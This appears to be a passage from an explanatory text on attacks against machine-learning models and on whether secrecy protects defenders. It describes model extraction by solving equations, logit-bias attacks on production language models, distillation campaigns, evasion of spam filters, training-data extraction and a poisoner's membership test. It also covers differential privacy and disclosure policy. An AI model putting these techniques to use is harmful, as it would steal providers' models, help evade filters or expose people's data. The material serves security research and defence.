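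Evading a model is easier than reconstructing it. Lowd and Meek's second algorithm starts from a message that passes the filter and gradually makes it more like the spammer's original by undoing changes or replacing two changes with one. The final message contains at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to pass, if all changes count equally.

They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features. In one test, the attacker could use only 1,000 English words chosen at random from the filter's list, about a third of 1 percent of the features. A typical run needed 12 changed words and about 9,000 queries against one filter, and 31 words and 23,000 queries against the other. Across all their tests, the attacker failed to find a starting point in 16 percent of runs against one filter and 28 percent against the other. A partial list of features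 was therefore usually enough to evade the filter, though it would not have been enough to copy it.

Many services also report how confident the model is, which makes copying much cheaper. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, begin with a logistic model that has d features. It reports the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Rearranging this gives

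ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker knows x and p, so each query gives one linear equation in the d weights and the offset b. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them if no equation follows from the others.

If the model has two features, an attacker needs only three queries to recover it. Suppose the model outputs 0.119 when both features are 0, 0.5 when only the first is 1, and 0.047 when only the second is 1. The left-hand sides are then −2, 0 and −3, so b is −2, the first weight is 2 and the second is −1. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so three would be enough even if a company had spent years collecting a million examples.

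Tramèr and colleagues trained target models on public data and then extracted them. For logistic models with two classes, they needed 41 queries on average. They also tested what happens when the service hides its confidence and returns only a label:

| Target | Answer | Average queries | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model, two classes | Confidence | 41 | 100% |
| Logistic model, two classes | Label only | 827 | over 99% |
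| Neural network with 20 hidden units | Confidence | 5,410 | over 99.9% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | Label only | 108,200 | 99.2% |

Lowd and Meek's method also worked on the two-class logistic models, but it needed about 2,050 queries, 50 times as many as solving equations. Decision trees have no smooth formula to solve, but each leaf tends to return its own confidence value. Tramèr and colleagues used these values to recognise which leaf an input had reached, then varied the input to find the rules that led there. They exactly copied a credit-scoring tree on the commercial service BigML with 1,150 queries.

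To solve the equations, the attacker must know x, the input to the model. BigML listed the input features and their types, but Amazon's service transformed the inputs before passing them to the model. It sorted each numeric input, such as a person's age, into ranges that held equal numbers of training examples. Tramèr and colleagues varied one input at a time and found the boundaries of the ranges from where the answer jumped. They could then transform inputs themselves and solve the equations as before. For a model with both numeric and categorical inputs, the whole attack took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents.

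An attacker can also learn about the secret training data from those boundaries. If the lowest of ten age ranges ends at 22, about a tenth of the people in the data are 22 or younger. The attacker could use such facts to make surrogate data more realistic.

Amazon's transformation was fairly simple, and Amazon had documented part of it. A malware detector that computes hundreds of undisclosed features from a whole file would be much harder to copy exactly. But an attacker can still imitate it with guessed features, as two security researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, did with Proofpoint's email filter in 2019. Proofpoint wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed, so anyone who could read the headers could see the scores without a special query interface. Pearce and Landers collected enough scores to train a copycat model, and used it to find out which words would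 improve an email's score.

### Recovering neural networks

Large neural networks have many parameters, and an attacker can't find them by simply solving equations. But since 2020, cryptographers have recovered small networks almost exactly. They noticed that a network resembles a cipher, because both alternate linear and non-linear steps and depend on hidden numbers.

The attacks apply to networks whose units compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output that sum or zero, whichever is larger. Such a network is linear until a unit switches on or off, at which point the network's output bends. An attacker who finds enough of a unit's bends can work out its weights, except for their overall scale and sign, which take further steps. The attacker recovers the first layer, uses it to recover the second, and continues through the last layer.

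The first attacks required the network's raw numerical outputs. An attacker who sees only labels can detect the bends only where they cross the boundary between two classes. In 2025, other researchers presented a method for this setting whose workload grows manageably with the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that the workload can instead grow exponentially with the network's depth. A unit that is almost always on hardly ever produces a bend, and the attack can't get past that unit without its weights. The paper proposes recovering those weights from bends in the next layer rather than waiting for the unit to switch.

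A year later, Ito, Miura and Todo carried out what they believe is the first complete attack of this kind on trained networks (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, 2026). The networks classified small pictures of digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. Using only the networks' output labels, they recovered every unit except those that were off at least 99 percent of the time. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5 to 100 percent of 100,000 test inputs, which were random noise rather than pictures.

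Extracting the networks with four hidden layers took about 5 billion queries, and extracting those with six took about 106 billion. At Amazon's 2016 price of a hundredth of a cent per query, that would cost about $530,000 and $10.6 million, for networks with about 14,000 parameters that anyone could train on a laptop. The attacker also has to know the network's layout, be able to submit any numbers as inputs, and rely on the target model using precise arithmetic. Exact extraction from labels is currently infeasible for a large image classifier. An evader doesn't need an exact copy, however, because attacks made with even a poor substitute can transfer to the original model.

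### Parts of commercial language models

Commercial language models are much larger still, and they take text as input, so an attacker can't nudge a number slightly and watch the output bend. But attackers have recovered parts of them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, went after the last layer. A language model processes a prompt p into a list of h internal numbers, g(p), and multiplies it by a matrix W to get one score for every token in its vocabulary:

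z = W · g(p)

The vocabulary is much larger than h. The LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and between 4,096 and 8,192 internal numbers. The lists of 32,000 scores can vary in only h independent directions, however many prompts the attacker sends. Similarly, dots on a tilted sheet of paper vary in only two directions, although the room has three dimensions. An attacker with more than h lists can count the directions and so learn h. The same calculation also gives W, multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix.

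No service returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's service returned only the most likely tokens with their probabilities, but it let users raise the score of any token they chose. Carlini and colleagues pushed unlikely tokens into the top five, four at a time, and compared them with a fifth token kept as a reference. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the exact width h of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000.

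They saw no obvious way to get past that one layer and no immediate practical use for it. OpenAI and Google changed their services anyway to make the attack harder or more expensive. Two years later, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, found that most commercial providers no longer let users adjust scores, and that they revealed the probability of only the token the model produced.

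A model that returns only text still leaks information about its size. Ellis and colleagues sent strange prompts that made the next token very unpredictable, and repeated each prompt until many of the same tokens had appeared under all of them. This gave them a table of probabilities, and they estimated the model's width by counting the independent directions in it. They also timed how long a model took to begin answering, which depends on its size. On 32 open models, whose true sizes are public, their estimate of the width was off by 23 percent on average. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53 percent.

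These figures are rough, and the attack needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost $200,000 at a dollar per million. A provider can also hide the remaining probability. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), OpenAI gave no access to probabilities for GPT-5, and Anthropic's interface didn't provide them either. So restricting the answers has protected the parameters of the largest models fairly well.

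### Copying what a model can do

Secrecy has worked less well at protecting what the models can do. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too, without learning any of the original's parameters, because it needs only a large collection of good answers.

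In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer.

In September, a joint advisory from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a broader accusation. It says that six named companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. This last claim is hard to judge from the published numbers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how large a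 part distillation plays in China's AI sector as a whole. The figures for Claude also come from a company that competes with the accused companies.

An attacker can apply the same technique to a spam or malware filter by training a surrogate on the filter's verdicts. The surrogate helps the attacker predict which inputs will evade the filter, without access to the filter's weights.

### Training data that models give away

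A model can leak its training data even if the data stays on a guarded server. In *membership inference*, an attacker who has a particular record tries to find out whether it was in the training set. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so unusually high confidence is evidence of membership. In *data extraction*, an attacker who doesn't have the record gets the model to reproduce it.

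For language models, membership inference is possible but unreliable. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker generous resources. They trained many reference models, with up to a billion parameters, on different samples of a public collection of web text. This let them compare the outputs of models trained on a given text with those of similar models that were not. In realistic settings, the chance that the attack ranked a random member of the training data above a random non-member stayed below 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Retraining the model could reverse many of the attack's verdicts on individual texts.

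Extraction can be far more successful, but mostly with famous texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that a model given 50 tokens from a book would produce exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for passages covering 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book. An even chance over 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 98.6 percent for each correct token. The largest models had not memorised most of the books in the study.

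Commercial models can do the same through their ordinary interfaces. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered about 77 percent of the same book, nearly word for word, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70 percent from xAI's Grok 3. Passages from this book appear widely on the web, which probably explains much of the result. A private email that occurs once in the training data is much less likely to be extracted.

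Simple classifiers can leak their training data too. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a model that scores inputs by comparing them with stored training examples, like the non-linear support vector machines described earlier. When the model stored 20 handwritten digits, solving its equations recovered recognisable copies of individual digits. When it stored 1,257 and the attacker assumed only 10, the attack seemed to produce an average digit for each class instead.

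They also showed that copying a model makes its training data easier to recover. An earlier attack on a face recogniser reconstructed a recognisable face by searching for the image the model most confidently assigned to a person. It needed about 20,600 queries per face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces on their own computer.

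### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, the standard defence against both kinds of leak, puts a number on how much one record can matter. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in S) + δ

The smaller ε is, the less the model reveals about whether the record was in the data. δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is zero, an attacker who starts out 50 percent sure that a record is in the data can become at most 73 percent sure when ε is 1 and 88 percent sure when ε is 2. An ε of 8 gives almost no guarantee, because the limit rises to 99.97 percent.

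Developers usually achieve this by capping the effect of each example on each training step and adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate or the training more expensive. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google detected no memorised training text in it, but said that it performed about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee covers only one sequence at a time, so it is weaker for anything that occurs in many sequences.

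Differential privacy doesn't keep the model secret. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training procedure that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. This procedure is perfectly private, but an attacker can still recover the weights with a few queries. Differential privacy also doesn't hide what the records have in common. A useful spam filter has to learn what spam looks like in general, and differential privacy is designed to allow that.

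This is why a data leak can seriously harm privacy without helping an evader much. If a hospital's model reveals one patient's record, the leak harms that patient but gives someone trying to fool the model only one example. The blurred average digit harms nobody's privacy but would be more useful for building a surrogate. Fraud detection is an exception, because a fraudster who recovers a customer's payment history can imitate that customer directly.

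A poisoner might gain more from membership inference than from any recovered record. An attacker who plants examples on the web normally can't tell whether the examples passed the defender's filters. If the planted text contains an invented phrase that occurs nowhere else, the attacker could test whether the finished model assigns that phrase a higher probability than similar phrases. This may work better than the weak results for ordinary text suggest, because the attacker chooses the text. Differential privacy would limit this test as well, unless the attacker planted many copies.

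### Making extraction harder

The simplest countermeasure is to return less precise answers. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, but they still worked much better than attacks using labels alone. Returning only labels multiplied the number of queries needed by 20 to 100, which matters if queries are expensive or limited. But it also makes the answers less useful to honest users, since a bank that sees only "fraud" can't decide which alerts to investigate first.

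Query limits work well against attacks that need billions of queries but poorly against attacks that need only 41. They also depend on knowing who is asking, because the operators of 24,000 accounts can keep each account below the limit and still collect millions of answers. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of queries per prompt, but noted that the provider would have to track all users together, which would put their privacy at risk.

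Providers can also look for suspicious patterns. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. At that rate, a campaign of 16 million exchanges would still yield between 160,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate can cover only distillation that Anthropic knows about, and distillers have reason to become harder to recognise. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies already spread their requests over several providers, switch routes automatically when one is blocked, and check answer quality for signs of countermeasures. Carlini and colleagues warn that earlier detectors of malicious queries were often vulnerable to attack themselves.

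Keeping the model for Chrome's filter on a server would have prevented anyone from reading its weights from memory. But the browser would then have had to send every page, or at least its features, to Google, which would have slowed browsing and revealed a great deal about users. Chrome avoided this by running the filter on the user's computer and sending Google only the addresses of suspicious pages. With the filter on their own computer, however, attackers could study it for as long as they needed and design phishing pages that never looked suspicious enough to send.

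## Does secrecy leave the defender better off?

A defender who keeps a secret may still not gain from it, because secrecy has drawbacks as well as benefits. The main benefit is that attacks take more effort, and an attacker's repeated queries and failed attempts can attract the defender's attention.

### Security as a game of incomplete information

In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) argues that defenders can gain by hiding their methods as well as their keys. The argument uses game theory's distinction between a player's secrets and their *type*. In poker, your secrets are the cards in your hand, and your type is how you play, including how much risk you like to take. Players in a game of *imperfect information* know each other's types but not each other's secrets, while in a game of *incomplete information* they don't know the types either.

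Kerckhoffs's principle treats security as a game of imperfect information, in which the attacker knows the cipher's algorithm (the player's type) but not its key (the player's cards). Pavlovic thinks that real security is a game of incomplete information, in which each side does better by studying the other's methods and obscuring its own. Under the usual security definitions, the attacker can probe the system freely but the system can't probe the attacker, which gives the attacker an advantage.

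Pavlovic illustrates this with a game about territory. Two players have equal forces spread along borders of fixed length, and each can see the other's next move at any point between points it controls. A defender who holds a compact fortress sees very little. The attacker surrounds it, sees where the defence is thinnest and pushes there. A defender who instead lets the attacker advance into a pocket can watch the attacker's moves inside it, and eventually contains the attack. Once inside, an intruder has to hide every telltale sign, because the defender needs to recognise only one.

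The game supports watching attackers more strongly than it supports hiding from them. A mail provider could publish its filter's design and still study how spammers probe it. Pavlovic says that obscuring the defender's type would help if the model were confirmed, and admits that real attackers, unlike the attacker in the game, won't take every bait.

Pavlovic also accepts that reverse engineering is easy and assumes that the attacker can read the system's code. The obscurity Pavlovic proposes is in the attacks, which are easy to run but very hard to invent. But this protection can disappear for everyone as soon as one person finds the attack and shares it. DVDs are a milder example. Each disc has to carry the key to its own encryption, so the copy protection depends on users not knowing where to look. Most users don't know, but they don't need to once someone has written a program that finds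 the key for them.

### How attackers of working systems behave

A secret that wouldn't stop an expert might still be useful if real attackers have limited skill or patience. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures, for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They found no incident in which anyone had used adversarial examples or computed gradients.

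A security company also gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from a phishing detector it was operating. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts then had to sort by hand. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found tricks known for decades.

They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose internals they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so the number of queries was a poor measure of how much work each team did.

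Network intrusion detection may be similar. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attacks on intrusion detectors are simple changes to the traffic that require no queries and no knowledge of the model.

These findings can be used to argue for or against secrecy. Attackers may guess because the companies hide their models, which would mean secrecy is working, or because guessing is good enough, which would mean secrecy isn't stopping them. The phishing data can't settle this because they come from a single detector. A better test would compare attacks on that detector with attacks on a similar one whose weights were public.

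The phishing sample could also miss skilled attacks because it consists of pages that the detector was unsure about. A skilled attacker working from a surrogate would try to make a page look clearly harmless, and such a page would never have reached the experts. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) instead examines messages that passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and were then reported by their recipients. It describes sophisticated evasion as increasingly common, although such evasion need not involve gradients or any knowledge of the model. Apruzzese and colleagues qualify the claim in their own title, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

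Documented attacks on working systems don't fill this gap very well. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others presented as real-world attacks, mostly from the MITRE ATLAS list. In some, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to.

A defender gains more from secrecy after blocking cheaper attacks because, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out, attackers choose the cheapest method that works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple trick costs a phisher $50, while an attack tailored to the model costs $500 if the model is public and $3,000 if it is secret. While the trick works, the phisher will use it, and secrecy makes no difference. Once the defender blocks the trick, secrecy deters any phisher who expects to earn between $500 and $3,000.

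The first layers of Facebook's spam detection are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer learns little from each attempt. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* suggests that attacks are harder for outsiders than the literature implies. Earlier studies had reported success rates above 95 percent with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the paper found such attacks less effective against real cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence can be worth having even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

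### What outsiders could have found

Secrecy also keeps out people who would report a flaw instead of exploiting it. Hall and colleagues describe how computer security came to depend on such people. The company RSA offered prizes to anyone who could find weaknesses in its systems, and many companies now pay for bug reports. When NIST chooses a new cryptographic standard, it requires entrants to publish full descriptions of their designs so that anyone can attack them. Companies then use the winning designs in products whose other details they keep secret, so a defender can open one part to scrutiny without revealing the rest.

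Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open code improves security only when people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. A small company that published its malware detector might attract more attackers than reviewers.

Still, outside testing has often mattered in machine learning. The ICLR defences and the keyed detector KIDS looked sound to their designers, but other researchers broke them after publication. A vendor that keeps its detector secret misses this kind of testing and may mistake a lack of reported attacks for safety. Its customers can test how many ordinary malicious files the product catches, but not how well it would perform against someone trying to evade it.

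Secrecy also hinders research. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 of which were about adversarial machine learning. They note that researchers struggle to find a working system they are allowed to test, or to build a realistic imitation. Vendors can fairly object that published attacks don't resemble attacks on their products, but this is partly because they don't give researchers access to those products.

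Flaws in a learned classifier are harder to fix than ordinary software bugs. When researchers find a software bug, they usually tell the developer privately and delay publication to allow time for a fix. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion by Sam Marks that AI security may be more like biosecurity, where vulnerabilities are hard to fix. A learned classifier has no faulty line of code to correct. Its developer can retrain it on the reported example, but a slightly different attack may still work, as Šrndić and Laskov found when they trained PDFrate's classifier on simulated attacks.

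This is a good reason to keep a specific attack confidential for longer than a software bug. It is a weaker reason to keep testers from examining the classifier, because a flaw that is hard to fix is best found before anyone relies on the product.

Another difference, according to Hall and colleagues, is that once people know which measure a system uses to make important decisions, they start to aim for the measure itself, which makes it less informative. Publishing how the system works could therefore make it less useful even if nobody breaks into it. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in computer security. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem for decisions such as loans, where many of the people who adapt to the rule are honest.

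### The price of opacity

*Strategic classification* is the study of classification when the people being classified change their features to get a better result. Most work in the field assumes that these people know the classifier. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when they have to guess it.

In their model, a bank chooses a rule f that approves or rejects applicants. Each applicant can alter some features at a cost, and does so if approval is worth more than the cost. The bank expects this and makes f stricter to compensate. If it keeps f secret, applicants look at other people's applications and results, form an estimate f̂, and adapt to that instead. Let err(f, f̂) be the share of applicants whom the bank misjudges when it uses f and they respond to f̂. The *price of opacity* is

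err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

which is the additional error that the bank makes by keeping its rule secret.

For example, suppose a bank's applicants have whole-number credit scores, and those who score 50 or more will repay. All applicants can raise their scores by up to 10 points without becoming more likely to repay, and they all think a loan is worth that effort. The bank therefore sets its cut-off at 60. If it publishes the cut-off, everyone from 50 to 59 moves up to 60 and gets a loan, while those with 49 or less can't reach it, so the bank makes no mistakes.

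Now suppose the bank hides the cut-off, and 200 of its 1,000 applicants score between 50 and 59, with 20 at each score.

| What applicants believe the cut-off is | Good applicants rejected | Bank's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (published) | 0 | 0% |
| 58 | 200 | 20% |
| 63 | 60 | 6% |
| Half believe 58, half believe 63 | 130 | 13% |

Applicants who believe the cut-off is 58 stop once they reach 58, or stay at 59 if they already score that, and the bank rejects them all. Those who believe it is 63 give up if they score 50, 51 or 52, because they think they can't reach it. The errors in the last row don't cancel out, even though the average guess is close to 60.

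A guess of 58 is quite good, since before anyone changes their score it is wrong only for the 40 applicants who score 58 or 59. But it changes the decision for 200 people, because applicants gather at the scores where the guess and the real rule disagree.

Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose decision changes in this way the enlargement set, E. They show that the bank would have approved all of them under a published rule and rejects all of them under a secret one. Secrecy therefore improves accuracy for the people in E who didn't deserve a loan and reduces it for those who did. Under the published rule, the undeserving ones were already mistakes, so their share can't exceed err(f, f). It follows that the price of opacity must be positive whenever

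P(E) > 2 · err(f, f)

For example, if the published rule misjudges 5 percent of applicants and secrecy changes the decision for 12 percent, secrecy corrects mistakes for at most 5 percent of applicants and introduces new ones for at least 7 percent.

They also simulated the process with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. The simulated applicants could change six features, such as how much they asked to borrow. Secrecy reduced the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few earlier decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With 4,096 decisions, most applicants changed their features in the right direction but often stopped short of the real boundary. Attackers who stop as soon as they fool their surrogate have the same problem, but a malware author can go further with little effort, whereas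 every change is a burden for a loan applicant.

Applicants who had seen few decisions suffered most. The bank rejected roughly half of the creditworthy people in this group whom it would have approved if they had known its rule. In another simulation, applicants learned from their contacts on Prosper's social network. One applicant would have got a loan with an unchanged application, but changed it because almost all of their contacts had been turned down, and the bank then rejected it.

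These results come from a model with no real applicants, and they depend on how the bank behaves. The bank in the model sets a strict rule designed for applicants who know it, then keeps the rule secret. If the bank in my invented example used a secret cut-off of 50 and nobody tried to raise their score, it would make no mistakes. But after a leak, everyone who scored 40 or more could get a loan. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where the price of opacity was negative, meaning that secrecy made the bank more accurate.

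The argument applies better to spam filters than to malware detectors. The sender of an honest newsletter may also rewrite it to avoid being blocked, but no malicious file should pass. A mail provider that explains what it expects from bulk senders helps the honest ones, though some spammers will read the explanation too.

### Revealing part of the rule

An institution can publish some information and keep the rest secret. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that revealing true but incomplete information can increase an institution's accuracy by giving qualified people enough information to pass without giving unqualified people enough to do the same.

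Suppose the bank can't change its cut-off of 55. If it publishes this, applicants who score 45 to 49 can reach 55 and get loans they won't repay. If it says only that the cut-off is somewhere from 55 to 60, cautious applicants will aim for 60 to be safe. Only those who score at least 50 can reach 60, so the others don't try. A bank that could move its cut-off could set it at 60 and publish it, so vagueness is most useful when the rule is hard to change. Vagueness fails if weaker applicants are willing to take the chance that 55 is enough.

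People also learn from experience. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) simulates people who don't know which of several classifiers is in use and who update their beliefs as they see its decisions. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) show that even if an institution responds by changing its classifier often, keeping the current one secret can make its decisions worse. In their model, people can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones.

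In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the institution chooses its classifier and an ambiguous public description of it together, to make its decisions as accurate as possible after people respond to that description.

### Credit scores and tax audits

Institutions often tell courts and regulators that if they disclosed how they make decisions, people would "game the system". Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, think this is true less often than institutions claim. They use "gaming" to mean changing one's behaviour to get a better decision without becoming better qualified for it. This requires a feature that is only loosely connected to what the institution wants to know, and that people can change without losing more than they gain. People also need to know enough about how the features combine to choose the right changes.

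Learning which features matter can lead people to become better qualified. For example, someone who starts paying on time after learning that lenders look at late payments becomes a better borrower. Other features are too hard to change. According to Cofone and Strandburg, Canadian banks disclose the measures they use to assess mortgages, such as income, employment and liquid assets, and this hasn't led to gaming.

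Their analysis suggests different answers for different parts of a decision system:

| What the institution discloses | How much it helps someone game the system |
|---|---|
| The outcome that the model predicts | Hardly at all, since the person can't change what it predicts |
| Where it gets data about people | Little, if third parties record the data |
| The list of features | Somewhat, if the features are cheap to change and not already obvious |
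| The weights | Most, because they show which changes matter |

They recommend disclosing the features but not the weights when knowing the weights would let people game the model. They also favour disclosing the training data, or at least its sources, so that outsiders can look for bias. That advice suits a lender that trains on its own loan records, but it is riskier for a developer that collects data from the web, because a poisoner can use a list of sources to choose where to plant examples.

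Tax audits are a harder case. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores tax returns to decide which to audit, and keeps both the scoring method and each person's score secret. Judges have accepted the argument that taxpayers who learn they are unlikely to be audited will cheat more. By Cofone and Strandburg's reasoning, whether secrecy helps should depend on the feature. Taxpayers can't easily change a wage that their employer reports, so disclosing that the IRS looks at wages would do little harm. But if the IRS published the exact size of deduction that triggers an audit, people could claim slightly less.

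Cofone and Strandburg say that even a linear model is hard to game if people know its features but not its weights, but in the PDF experiments, attackers with exactly that knowledge evaded a linear detector almost every time. The difference is mostly in how hard it is to change the features and collect labelled examples. An attacker can easily add a keyword to a PDF and can collect hundreds of labelled files in an afternoon, whereas raising one's income is difficult and other people's loan files are private. Privacy is the weaker obstacle, because people can pool what they know. Ghalme and colleagues mention a project in which members of the public donated their data to help reverse-engineer SCHUFA, Germany's secret credit score. Disclosing features without weights is therefore safe mainly when the features are hard to fake.

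Institutions also have reasons to exaggerate the danger, because secrecy can hide bias or careless design. This benefits the people who built the system, even if it doesn't benefit the public. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that an institution worried about gaming could instead invest in features that are harder to game, much as Xu and colleagues recommended for PDF detectors.

### Confidential access for auditors

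A company can also let a few outsiders examine what it won't publish. Hall and colleagues (2025) list hiring independent auditors among the practices that have strengthened computer security, and note that companies often commit in advance to releasing the auditors' report. An auditor with a malware detector's weights could run the worst-case tests that ordinary researchers can't, and customers could compare the results without seeing the weights. If a flaw is hard to fix, the auditor could report it without publishing instructions for exploiting it. Auditors could also confidentially check a system like the one the IRS uses to select tax returns for audit, looking for bias without telling taxpayers how to avoid an audit.

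Hall and colleagues argue that people can learn little about a model's behaviour from its design unless they also have the training data, but that publishing the data may be illegal. They note that researchers who study passwords and fingerprints can analyse private data in a closed setting. Auditors could examine training data in the same way, on the company's own computers.

A handful of auditors will miss things that a large community would find, and a company that pays for the audit can limit what it covers. Hall and colleagues report that AI developers have told some researchers to redact parts of their findings. Each auditor with a copy of the weights could also leak them. Having auditors work on the company's premises reduces that risk. A commitment to publish, made before the company knows the results, prevents it from releasing only favourable reports.
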